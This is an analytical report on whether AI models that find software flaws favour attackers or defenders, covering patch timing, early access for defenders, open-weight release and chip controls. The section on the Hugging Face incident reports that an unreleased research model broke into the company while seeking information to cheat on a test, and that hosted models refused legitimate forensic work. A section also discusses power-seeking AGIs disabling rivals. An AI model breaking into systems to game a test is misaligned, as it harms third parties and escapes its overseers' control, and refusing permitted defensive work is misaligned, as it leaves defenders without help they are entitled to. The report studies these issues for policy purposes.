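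The ratio between the attacker's effort and the defenders' follows the same curve. To get nine flaws that the defenders have missed, an attacker must find 10 if the defenders find 10, only 18 if they find 50, and 90 if they find 90.

The last column shows that at an x of 0.9, an attacker who needs only one usable flaw is still almost certain to have it, even though the number of usable flaws has fallen back to nine. To bring that chance below 10%, both sides would have to find each flaw with a probability of about 99.9%. A government should therefore ask whether an attacker needs one flaw or many before it concludes that a falling count makes it safer.

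Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions, where equal growth in both forces first helps the attacker and then the defender. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points, each defending unit stops two attacking units, and at most one unit can usefully fight for either side at a single point. With one unit each, the defender spreads its force evenly over all ten points, the attacker concentrates on one, and 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attackers get through.

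The reversal happens if a defender can stop attacks at any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way long before there are enough to cover every approach to a ship. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping its target, and each missile that survives has an 80% chance of hitting. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 2.4 hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce 24. In a contest like this, equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker.

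Software could also differ from the simple model. If both sides use the same AI model to search, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. With a correlation of 0.5 between their discoveries, attackers have half as many flaws to themselves as they would with no correlation, at every level of effort. But programmers keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that for defence to win in the long run, defenders would have to find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

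### How slow patching spoils the result

In the calculation, defenders repaired each flaw as soon as they found it. Suppose instead that, of the flaws they find, they repair only a share q before attackers can use them. Attackers then have 100x(1 − qx) usable flaws.

| Share repaired in time, q | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
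| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 45 | 73.8 | 80 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when x is 1/(2q). If defenders repair at most half of the flaws in time, x never passes that peak, and better tools for finding flaws always help attackers more. Even if defenders repair 80%, perfect searching leaves attackers with twice as many usable flaws as they had when x was 0.1.

Attackers can also learn from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If q is 50% and attackers learn about every unrepaired flaw in this way, their total rises from 9.5 to 14 when x is 0.1, and from 49.5 to 54 when x is 0.9. The increase is 4.5 in both cases, but it is proportionally larger when x is low and attackers find few flaws themselves.

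Slow repairs are currently a serious problem for defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 63 days for the software sector to fix a known flaw. Attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack within hours, instead of the days or weeks it once took.

Some defenders do much better than average. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws. According to Landolt and colleagues, that was roughly ten times as many as it had found with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

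This shows that AI can greatly increase x and that a well-organised defender can keep up with its own discoveries. It doesn't show whether browsers have passed the point where more searching favours defence, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Suppose attackers had used the same two models and independently found as many flaws as Mozilla. The number known only to attackers would have risen from about 25 to 26 with the new model if Firefox had 300 flaws to begin with, and from about 27 to 247 if it had 3,000.

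Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling of experts in 2025 suggesting that AI may favour offence in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. Zhang adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. This unreliability would keep q low even if x rose quickly. The poll only records opinions, but its result fits the repair times better than a model with instant patching does.

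### When publishing research helps attackers

In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of its language model GPT-2, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before telling the public. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers could build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

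In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether those arguments work for AI research. They first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from each other. If they would, publishing it does little extra harm.

Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes sense for a shared rule, since otherwise every team could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a developer predicting the effect of its own release still has to consider how soon a rival will publish.

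Attackers must also be able to use what they read, which may take years of experience and an expensive laboratory. The people who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose publication raises the chance of applying a method from 0% to 5% for a novice, from 10% to 60% for a competent criminal group, and from 90% to 95% for an intelligence agency. The criminal group gains 50 percentage points, while the novice and the agency gain 5 each.

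The zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train the model. Publishing only the paper would therefore keep the capability from some attackers, at least until someone turned it into an easy tool.

To assess how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would learn something new from it, how many people would then work on a solution, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it. A warning does little good if the danger is already obvious or nobody can do anything about it.

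The case for disclosing software flaws is strong on most of these questions. Attackers may find a flaw without help, a programmer can often write a complete repair within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. The case for disclosing a new method of making a dangerous virus is much weaker. Attackers are less likely to make a scientific discovery by themselves, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. The case for publication might be stronger if scientists could develop an effective treatment quickly.

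Physical systems can be difficult to repair even when everyone understands the flaw. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks building by building. Nuclear research helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design that helps one country make a bomb does not help its neighbour build a shelter.

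Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble these harder cases. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by telephone, which works because people recognise each other by voice. Society cannot easily change that habit. Software might detect the fake, but telephone companies would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detection.

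They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy.

Their contrast between software and AI is less clear for models that find software flaws. Defenders can patch the flaws such a model finds, an option they lack against fake voices. But releasing the model is like disclosing flaws in thousands of programs at once, including programs that nobody maintains. People who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before disclosing it. Here every maker would need a warning, and the model's developer can come close to that by giving defenders the model first.

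### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* models this decision as a Stackelberg game, in which the laboratory moves first. It can give the defender exclusive access to a new model for a chosen number of weeks, release the model to both sides immediately, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 rounds, each representing a week.

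In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker must either find the flaw and prepare an attack, or wait for a patch and learn from that. Each side can see the other's progress. An attack does 1 unit of damage a week, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every week of delay.

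A better model makes each step more likely to succeed. Landolt and colleagues estimate that Mythos has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week, compared with 22% for Opus 4.6. For preparing an attack, the weekly estimates are 26% and 14%. Dividing 1 by each probability gives the average number of weeks a step takes, and adding these averages gives the times below for a single flaw. These times leave out what the attacker can learn from a patch.

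| Who has Mythos instead of Opus 4.6 | Attack ready after | Patch released after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model, Mythos, speeds up the attacker by 4.6 weeks and the defender by 3, so the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has Mythos, the patch comes out before the attack is ready.

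The result is similar in the full game. If both sides switch from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses, which include a small cost for each action, change little, falling from 13.79 to 13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, because both sides have better models but the defender is only slightly better off.

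With two flaws, the laboratory does best by giving the defender Mythos 24 weeks early. Attack frequency falls to 0.27, and the defender's losses fall by 3.48, or about a quarter. The delay costs the laboratory 1.2, at an assumed 0.05 a week, so the policy is clearly worthwhile in the model.

The recommended length is much less certain than the recommendation itself. It falls to 12 weeks with one flaw, and it gets shorter as the losses from delay grow. Landolt and colleagues have no data on those losses, so they try a range of values. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, far more than the game can handle, and we cannot simply extend a result for one or two flaws to that many.

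The finding that early access helps the defender in this game is also unsurprising. An attacker with the better model could always act as if it had the worse one, so delaying the attacker's access to the better model can never make the defender worse off. The useful results are about how large the benefit is and whether it justifies the delay.

Landolt and colleagues also tested which probabilities matter most, and found that the speed of testing and writing patches had the largest effects on the success of attacks and on the defender's welfare. Attackers would gain almost nothing from studying patches if users installed them in about two weeks instead of nine. Governments and software companies could work to speed up patching whatever the laboratory decides.

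Landolt and colleagues produced the estimates by asking GPT-5.1 to answer as five different security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, using published tests of each AI model's abilities. They then re-solved the game 150 times for each step from one model to the next, varying the estimates according to how much the five sets of answers differed. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of these runs.

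Those percentages are little help in judging whether the policy is right. Five personas of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent experts. The personas also had to convert scores on short tests into weekly chances of success in real organisations. If GPT-5.1 consistently overestimates how quickly companies test patches, averaging the five answers will not correct the error. Records of how long real teams take with each model would be a better basis for the estimates.

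The most important assumption is that the laboratory alone decides when the attacker gets a better model. Open models have recently taken four to seven months to match the leaders' cyber capabilities, so an attacker could obtain a substitute within the twenty-four weeks (about five and a half months) and end the defender's advantage early. The game also has a single defender, so it can't show what happens to a small software project that the laboratory leaves out of its early-access programme.

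### When one actor can defeat the rest

In both the table and the game, the result depends largely on who finishes first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same idea in a draft on what they call the "polarity problem", which is whether a single AGI will disable all its rivals or several will survive. They assume that AGIs act independently and seek power.

The first AGI prepares an attack, which takes time AT. The second appears after a lag LT and prepares a defence, which takes time DT. The first prevails if

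AT < LT + DT

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 20. If the second system is 5 days behind, it is ready on day 25 and survives. If it is 15 days behind, the attack comes first. The time a system needs to become capable of either action makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

We can apply the inequality to software by treating the defender's early access as a negative lag. With Mythos, the average defender needs 10.2 weeks to release a patch and nine more for everyone to install it, while the attacker needs 7.1 weeks. So the defender must start about 12 weeks before the attacker to finish first. This estimate ignores luck and anything the attacker achieves with an older model, but it is close to the head start recommended in the full game for one flaw.

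Nobody knows the lag, attack time or defence time for AGI, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. One system is certain to prevail if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In their example, someone who expects the lag to last months and the other two times to last days gives that outcome at least a 92% chance. If they instead expect an attack to take about 30 days, a defence about 3 days and the lag to last about 15 days, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance falls to 0.3%.

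Faster proliferation shortens the lag, which makes several systems more likely to survive. More rivals also make a successful attack harder, since the leader has to defeat all of them. A system that is unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival might attack first. Making failure worse for the attacker should also discourage attacks.

The model leaves out bargaining and repeated conflict, and it assumes that a completed defence works permanently. That assumption is doubtful for cyber conflict, because software constantly needs new patches. If defences were temporary, the leader could keep attacking until one attack succeeded.

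Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with several AGIs than with one. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is a 90% chance that a single dominant AGI would not share them, whereas a large population would probably include some allies. They accept that people could still die in a long war between the systems. They also warn that encouraging more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

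## Whom withholding a model delays

Unlike the attacker in *The Oracle's Gambit*, real attackers may be able to steal a model, distil it or download a competitor's. Withholding a model therefore delays only people without a good substitute, and many of them may be defenders.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that we should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the misuse it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. If a model gives someone facts about a pathogen that are also on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the facts are.

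Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step assessment. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend against the added risk and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they do not show by themselves that open models increase the danger.

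Whom withholding a model delays depends on the type of misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools to do this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the offence-defence balance would not change much. In late 2026 a government could not take either assumption for granted.

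A model's marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A new open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with an open model that came out last month. If ten developers in turn publish slightly more dangerous models, each can truthfully claim to add little risk, although the ten releases together add a lot. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A substitute that is good enough for an intelligence agency may also be useless to a teenager, but Zhang notes that risk assessments often fail to specify the attacker.

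Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their framework as a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed. Commey tries to do both, and estimates separately how long withholding a model would delay each group.

### Three groups and four policies

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and the scattered defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. For opportunistic adversaries, Commey adds a constant yearly harm, which is higher when access is easier, instead of modeling a wait.

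The developer chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers or restricts access in some other way. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, or with minimal restrictions.

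The table gives Commey's baseline inputs and the resulting welfare, which is discounted benefits minus discounted harm and one-time costs. Defensive reach is the share of the defending population that can use the model. All the values are illustrative, and only differences in welfare matter.

| Policy | Defensive reach | Yearly benefits besides security | Yearly opportunistic misuse | One-time cost of irreversible release | Welfare |
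|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window, before release | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.38, paid at release | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The window performs best, but only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Its best length is 1.72 years. Commey limited the window to two years at most and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

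Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, so the safeguards affect only opportunistic misusers and defenders. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. At these values, the safeguards do more good than harm. Over time, they prevent misuse worth 1.10 and reduce the one-time cost by 0.14, but they also reduce other benefits by 0.17 and cause a loss of 0.22 by weakening defence.

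Someone could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which would let opportunists avoid them too. But with the other inputs unchanged, the safeguards would be worth having even if they deterred only about 15% of opportunistic misuse.

### Time lost by attackers and defenders

To compare the delays, Commey calculates how much discounted time each group spends with the capability. At a discount rate ρ of 0.35, having it permanently from today is worth 1/0.35, or 2.86 discounted years. Having it from year T onwards is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. When T is random with a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so a group's expected discounted access is

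A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 years, for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90 years, for defenders.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted access if the developer withholds | Loss compared with immediate release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 2.09 years | 0.77 years |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 1.90 years | 0.95 years |
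| Opportunists with no substitute | no end | 0 | 2.86 years |

Withholding a model delays everyone, but defenders lose 0.95 discounted years of access while the adversaries it is meant to stop lose 0.77. By itself, this difference is a weak reason to doubt the policy, because withholding also stops opportunists and a year of adversary access may do more harm than a year of defender access prevents. If it does twice as much, withholding prevents 1.54 units of harm and gives up 0.95 units of protection.

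A government may care more about a particular date than about the discounted total. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the group's expected gain from release at that time is this chance multiplied by the model's usefulness to the group. After one year, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, release would help defenders more at that point.

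In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Nobody has a substitute when the developer makes its decision, so release adds most to whoever can do most with the model. Release therefore adds more to sophisticated adversaries for the first seven months and more to defenders after that. A developer worried about attacks in the next few months could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from one planning for the next five years.

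The defenders might also be the faster group. In one of Commey's examples, they wait eight months on average and the adversaries wait five years. After a year, release has added almost four times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders.

### When release beats control

The faster adversaries can get a substitute, the less harm controlled access prevents. In a simplified version of the model where harm is proportional to capability, Commey finds the rate of substitution above which release is better than controlled access.

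Let H be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries do once they have the capability. Delaying them prevents H/(λ + ρ) in discounted harm, where λ is now the adversaries' rate. Let X be the net value of everything else that release changes: what defenders and other users gain, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Release is better when X is larger than H/(λ + ρ). Rearranging gives the threshold,

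λ* = H/X − ρ

If H is 1 and X is 0.8, the threshold is 0.90, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.1 years, and the baseline rate of 0.95 is just above it. If X is 0.5 instead, the threshold rises to 1.65, and release is better only if adversaries wait less than about seven months on average.

Sometimes no threshold exists. If X is zero or negative, for instance because opportunistic misuse outweighs all the benefits, control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If X is at least H/ρ, or 2.86 in this example, release is better even if they never find one. Proof that a hostile state already has an equivalent model therefore shows that withholding will not delay that state, but the decision still depends on whether X is positive.

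In the full model, harm rises disproportionately as adversaries get further ahead of defenders. With the other inputs at their baseline values, controlled access beats safeguarded open weights only if sophisticated adversaries wait more than about three years on average.

Most of this apparently strong argument for release comes from an assumption. Moving from controlled access to safeguarded open weights reduces the harm from sophisticated adversaries by 0.59, because more defenders get the model and get it immediately. Opportunistic misuse rises by 0.60, which cancels this gain, and the irreversibility of release subtracts another 0.38. Release comes out ahead only because of 0.74 in other benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. If these benefits were less than about half as large, controlled access would come out ahead.

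### Whether defenders use their head start

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete this work at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute. The second is the chance that at least one of these happens before the window closes.

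At the baseline μ of 2.5, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries find a substitute in three months, the same window succeeds 11% of the time.

| Length of window | Defenders need 5 months, adversaries 1.05 years | Defenders need 5 months, adversaries 6 months | Defenders need 2 years, adversaries 3 months |
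|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 42% | 38% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 55% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 56% | 11% |

Extending the window beyond six months achieves little in any column. Halving the defenders' average time helps more, raising the success rate of a one-year window in the baseline from 70% to 84%. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software, because a date doesn't show whether anyone is protected.

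The formula describes a typical defender. At 70%, an average of 30 out of 100 such organisations would still be too late, and an attacker may need only one of them. The formula also leaves out the chance that a selected defender leaks the model or installs a patch that does not work.

### What the simulation can and cannot tell a government

Since the baseline is only one set of guesses, Commey also ran the simulation described earlier, with 2,048 combinations of inputs spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restriction in 6.8%.

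Nobody knows how likely each combination of inputs is, so these shares are not the chances that each policy is right. The simulation gives the same weight to a world where adversaries find substitutes at a third of the defenders' rate as to one where they find them at three times that rate. As the ranges widen, the share for controlled access rises from 7.7% to 32.3%, almost level with the 33.4% for safeguarded weights.

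The percentages also don't measure how much each policy wins by. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01, which is practically a tie. A policy could win by a tiny margin at most points and cause a disaster at the others.

The simulation is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Controlled access wins at 25.3% of points in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution and 12.9% in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. In this model, the number of unskilled people who would misuse an easily available version matters more than whether China or a criminal group will soon have the capability anyway. Debates about open models often concentrate on the latter.

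### Assumptions that change the ranking

Commey assumes that adversaries' and defenders' waits are independent, which rules out foreign releases that equip both on the same day. If such releases arrive at a rate of 0.60 a year, and other routes add 0.35 for adversaries and 0.10 for defenders, the average waits and the 0.18-year difference in access do not change. But the discounted time when adversaries but not defenders have the capability falls from 0.45 to 0.24 years. This makes controlled access somewhat better, though not by enough to change the baseline ranking.

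The assumption that substitutes arrive at a constant rate also matters, because a defender-first window is more attractive when competitors are predictable. Open models have recently followed closed ones at fairly regular intervals of several months, which suggests a more predictable wait than a constant rate implies. If a substitute always arrived after exactly six months, defenders who need five months on average would finish in time in 71% of cases, compared with 55% in the table above for a one-year window and a random wait averaging six months.

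In the model, access is all or nothing, but developers already offer it in degrees. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme with several levels of access (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Higher levels of verification gave access to more powerful features.

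Commey's four policies don't include a permanent version of this arrangement, in which selected defenders keep their access indefinitely and the developer never publishes the weights. With the baseline inputs for the window, welfare under that policy would be about −0.67, or −0.95 if we also include the model's discounted yearly cost of delay. Either figure is better than the result for any of the four policies.

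This shows that controlled access does badly in the baseline partly because Commey gives it so little defensive reach. For a developer that can vet many defenders quickly, it is a better alternative to publishing than it is in the model. But this does not prove that permanent vetting is best, because controlled systems in the baseline never suffer a large one-time loss, for example when thieves break into the provider or a government abuses its power over it.

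Commey considers the most consequential structural assumption to be that open weights always bring at least as much benefit as controlled access. The simulation varies the size of the benefits of openness but not this order. The assumption may be wrong for very large models, since a small hospital that can't run Kimi K3 might gain more from a cheap hosted service.

Nobody has measured the rates. We know some release dates. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after eleven days. But we can't tell from these dates when a particular criminal group or hospital could use the models. We can't tell from prices either. Commey cites AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, but these estimates leave out the attacker's staff and the work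 of getting into a real target.

### Why developers publish or withhold

So far the question has been which policy is best for society. A company also considers its profits and may bear only part of the harm. In Commey's version, the company maximises profit minus a share χ of the discounted harm.

Suppose controlled access earns a company 1 unit more than publishing but causes 3 units more harm, because many defenders lack the model. A company that bears 10% of the harm will choose controlled access, since it gains 1 and loses only 0.3. It would publish only if it bore more than a third of the harm. If publishing is instead the more profitable and more harmful option, then with the same numbers the company will publish too much.

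Companies have commercial reasons both to sell access to their models and to publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Subscriptions also give a provider data about its users and make them dependent on it. Meta, however, has acknowledged that it benefits when many developers build on its open Llama models. A company can also publish a model to make a competitor's paid product less valuable.

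*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each team chooses whether to open its model, and wants the largest possible lead over its best rival or the smallest possible deficit. A team that opens its model gains from other people's improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals can also learn from the model. The team opens its model if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position.

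Suppose three teams have scores of 100, 90 and 60, and opening a model always gives its owner 8 points. Only the last team opens its model. The leader learns little from it and gains 3 points, so the last team's deficit shrinks from 40 to 35. If the second team opened its model, the leader would gain 10 points, and the second team's deficit would grow from 10 to 12. If the leader opened its model, the second team would gain 12 points, and the leader's advantage would shrink from 10 to 6.

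*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of firms' profits. The further a firm is ahead of the open alternatives, the more it gains by staying closed, and it may even want to make the open ecosystem less efficient. This fits a market in which the leading American companies keep their best models closed while trailing competitors publish theirs.

Regulation can change a close decision. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from certain duties, which saves their developers money. If the exemption were worth 3 points to the second team in the example, the team would gain 11 points by opening its model and would publish it. Developers can also choose to be partly open. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) considers firms that release partly open models below the threshold for open source.

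Mladenovic and colleagues also claim that the teams maximise total scientific progress when each follows the rule above. This does not seem correct if rivals learn from open models. In the example, the second team would add at least 18 points to total progress by opening its model (8 for itself and 10 for the leader), but it stays closed because it cares only about its relative position. Total progress would also be a poor measure of welfare here, since the model contains no misuse and no defenders.

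The race model shows why Commey's substitution rates may change when a leader changes its policy. If the leader withholds its AI model, the people it excludes may turn to whichever competitor publishes, which increases that competitor's reward for publishing. Withholding could then make substitutes arrive sooner. Neither the race model nor Commey's includes this effect, and its size is unknown.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

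In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

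Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models in its first account, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work.

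In Commey's view, the case shows that a defender can have an account with a provider and still lack effective access, a problem the attackers' system did not have. The case also shows the value of an open model that a defender can run privately. A developer that publishes nothing should therefore have another way to help defenders in an emergency.

The case is much weaker evidence that developers should publish their most capable models. Hugging Face could immediately use GLM-5.2 as an adequate substitute, so publishing Opus or Fable might have added little. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped to run large models. Nobody tested the same log on several models under the same conditions, and we cannot infer from one incident how often safeguards block legitimate work.

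Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own computers. Commey suggests two other solutions that would not require public release. A provider could unlock its model for identified emergency teams, or give vetted organisations a private copy.

The source of the attack also complicates the argument for withholding. OpenAI said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, looking for information that would help them cheat. After investigating, it named an unreleased research model as the main cause. Keeping that model from the public did not protect Hugging Face from it. Commey's model doesn't include this kind of accident, because it covers only misuse by people.

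### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced its own release decision a few weeks later. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

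OpenAI decided to release the model but restrict what most customers could do with it. It planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

This resembles a defender-first window, except that OpenAI announced no plan to publish Astra's weights at the end, so it is closer to the permanent vetting that Commey leaves out. Most people could not use Astra's full hacking abilities, but a writer or an accountant could still use the rest of the model. That avoids some of the lost benefits that count against controlled access in Commey's baseline.

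However, we cannot conclude from the restriction that defenders gained a useful head start. We would need to know how quickly the testers repaired their systems, which important organisations OpenAI left out, and when attackers obtained a comparable model. Counting the organisations with access would not be enough, because some may never have used it to protect their systems. We also cannot infer how much OpenAI was motivated by safety and how much by the market for cyber defence, since limited access could serve both.

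## What a delay is worth

OpenAI's limits on Astra keep its hacking abilities from attackers only until another developer offers something comparable. Governments can try to delay that, mainly by controlling who may buy or rent the specialised chips needed to train large models. A six-month delay can remove most of the danger or almost none of it, depending on what people do in the meantime.

### Why controls on chips mostly postpone

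Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it, but very few companies can make an advanced chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for such chips in 2020. A large training run also needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is difficult to hide.

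The same paper explains why this kind of control weakens as training gets cheaper. Developers may also learn to split a training run across several small data centres, which inspectors would find harder to spot. A government that limits a rival's chips therefore delays the rival from reaching a fixed level of capability, but usually doesn't prevent it.

That conclusion assumes that efficiency keeps improving, that the rival shares in the improvement, and that the government does not tighten the limit just as fast. Efficiency has improved for over a decade, but it could stall before a particular capability fits within the limit. A rival may also have to wait to obtain secret methods, which would lengthen the delay without making it permanent. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3.92 a year, the government would have to cut the rival's budget by about three-quarters every year to keep the rival's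 capabilities constant.

### How long exposure lasts

Suppose a developer reaches a dangerous capability today and attackers get it S months from now. Protection against it takes P months to put in place, and work on the protection starts in month B. Exposure is the time between the spread of the capability and the completion of the protection:

exposure = B + P − S

or zero if the protection is ready first.

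If the capability spreads after 4 months and protection takes 12, people who start work today face 8 months of exposure. A control that delays the spread by 6 months cuts this to 2. But if they start only when the capability spreads and they see attackers using it, exposure lasts 12 months with or without the control, and the control only makes it begin 6 months later.

| When work on protection starts | Exposure if the capability spreads after 4 months | Exposure if it spreads after 10 months |
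|---|---:|---:|
| 8 months before the first developer has it | 0 | 0 |
| When the first developer has it | 8 months | 2 months |
| 3 months later | 11 months | 5 months |
| When attackers have it | 12 months | 12 months |

Eight months of warning are worth as much here as eight months of delay. Faster work is just as useful, and it helps even those who start late. Cutting P from 12 months to 6, for example, halves the exposure in the last row. But a delay can make people complacent. If each month of delay leads them to start half a month later, a six-month delay shortens exposure by only three months.

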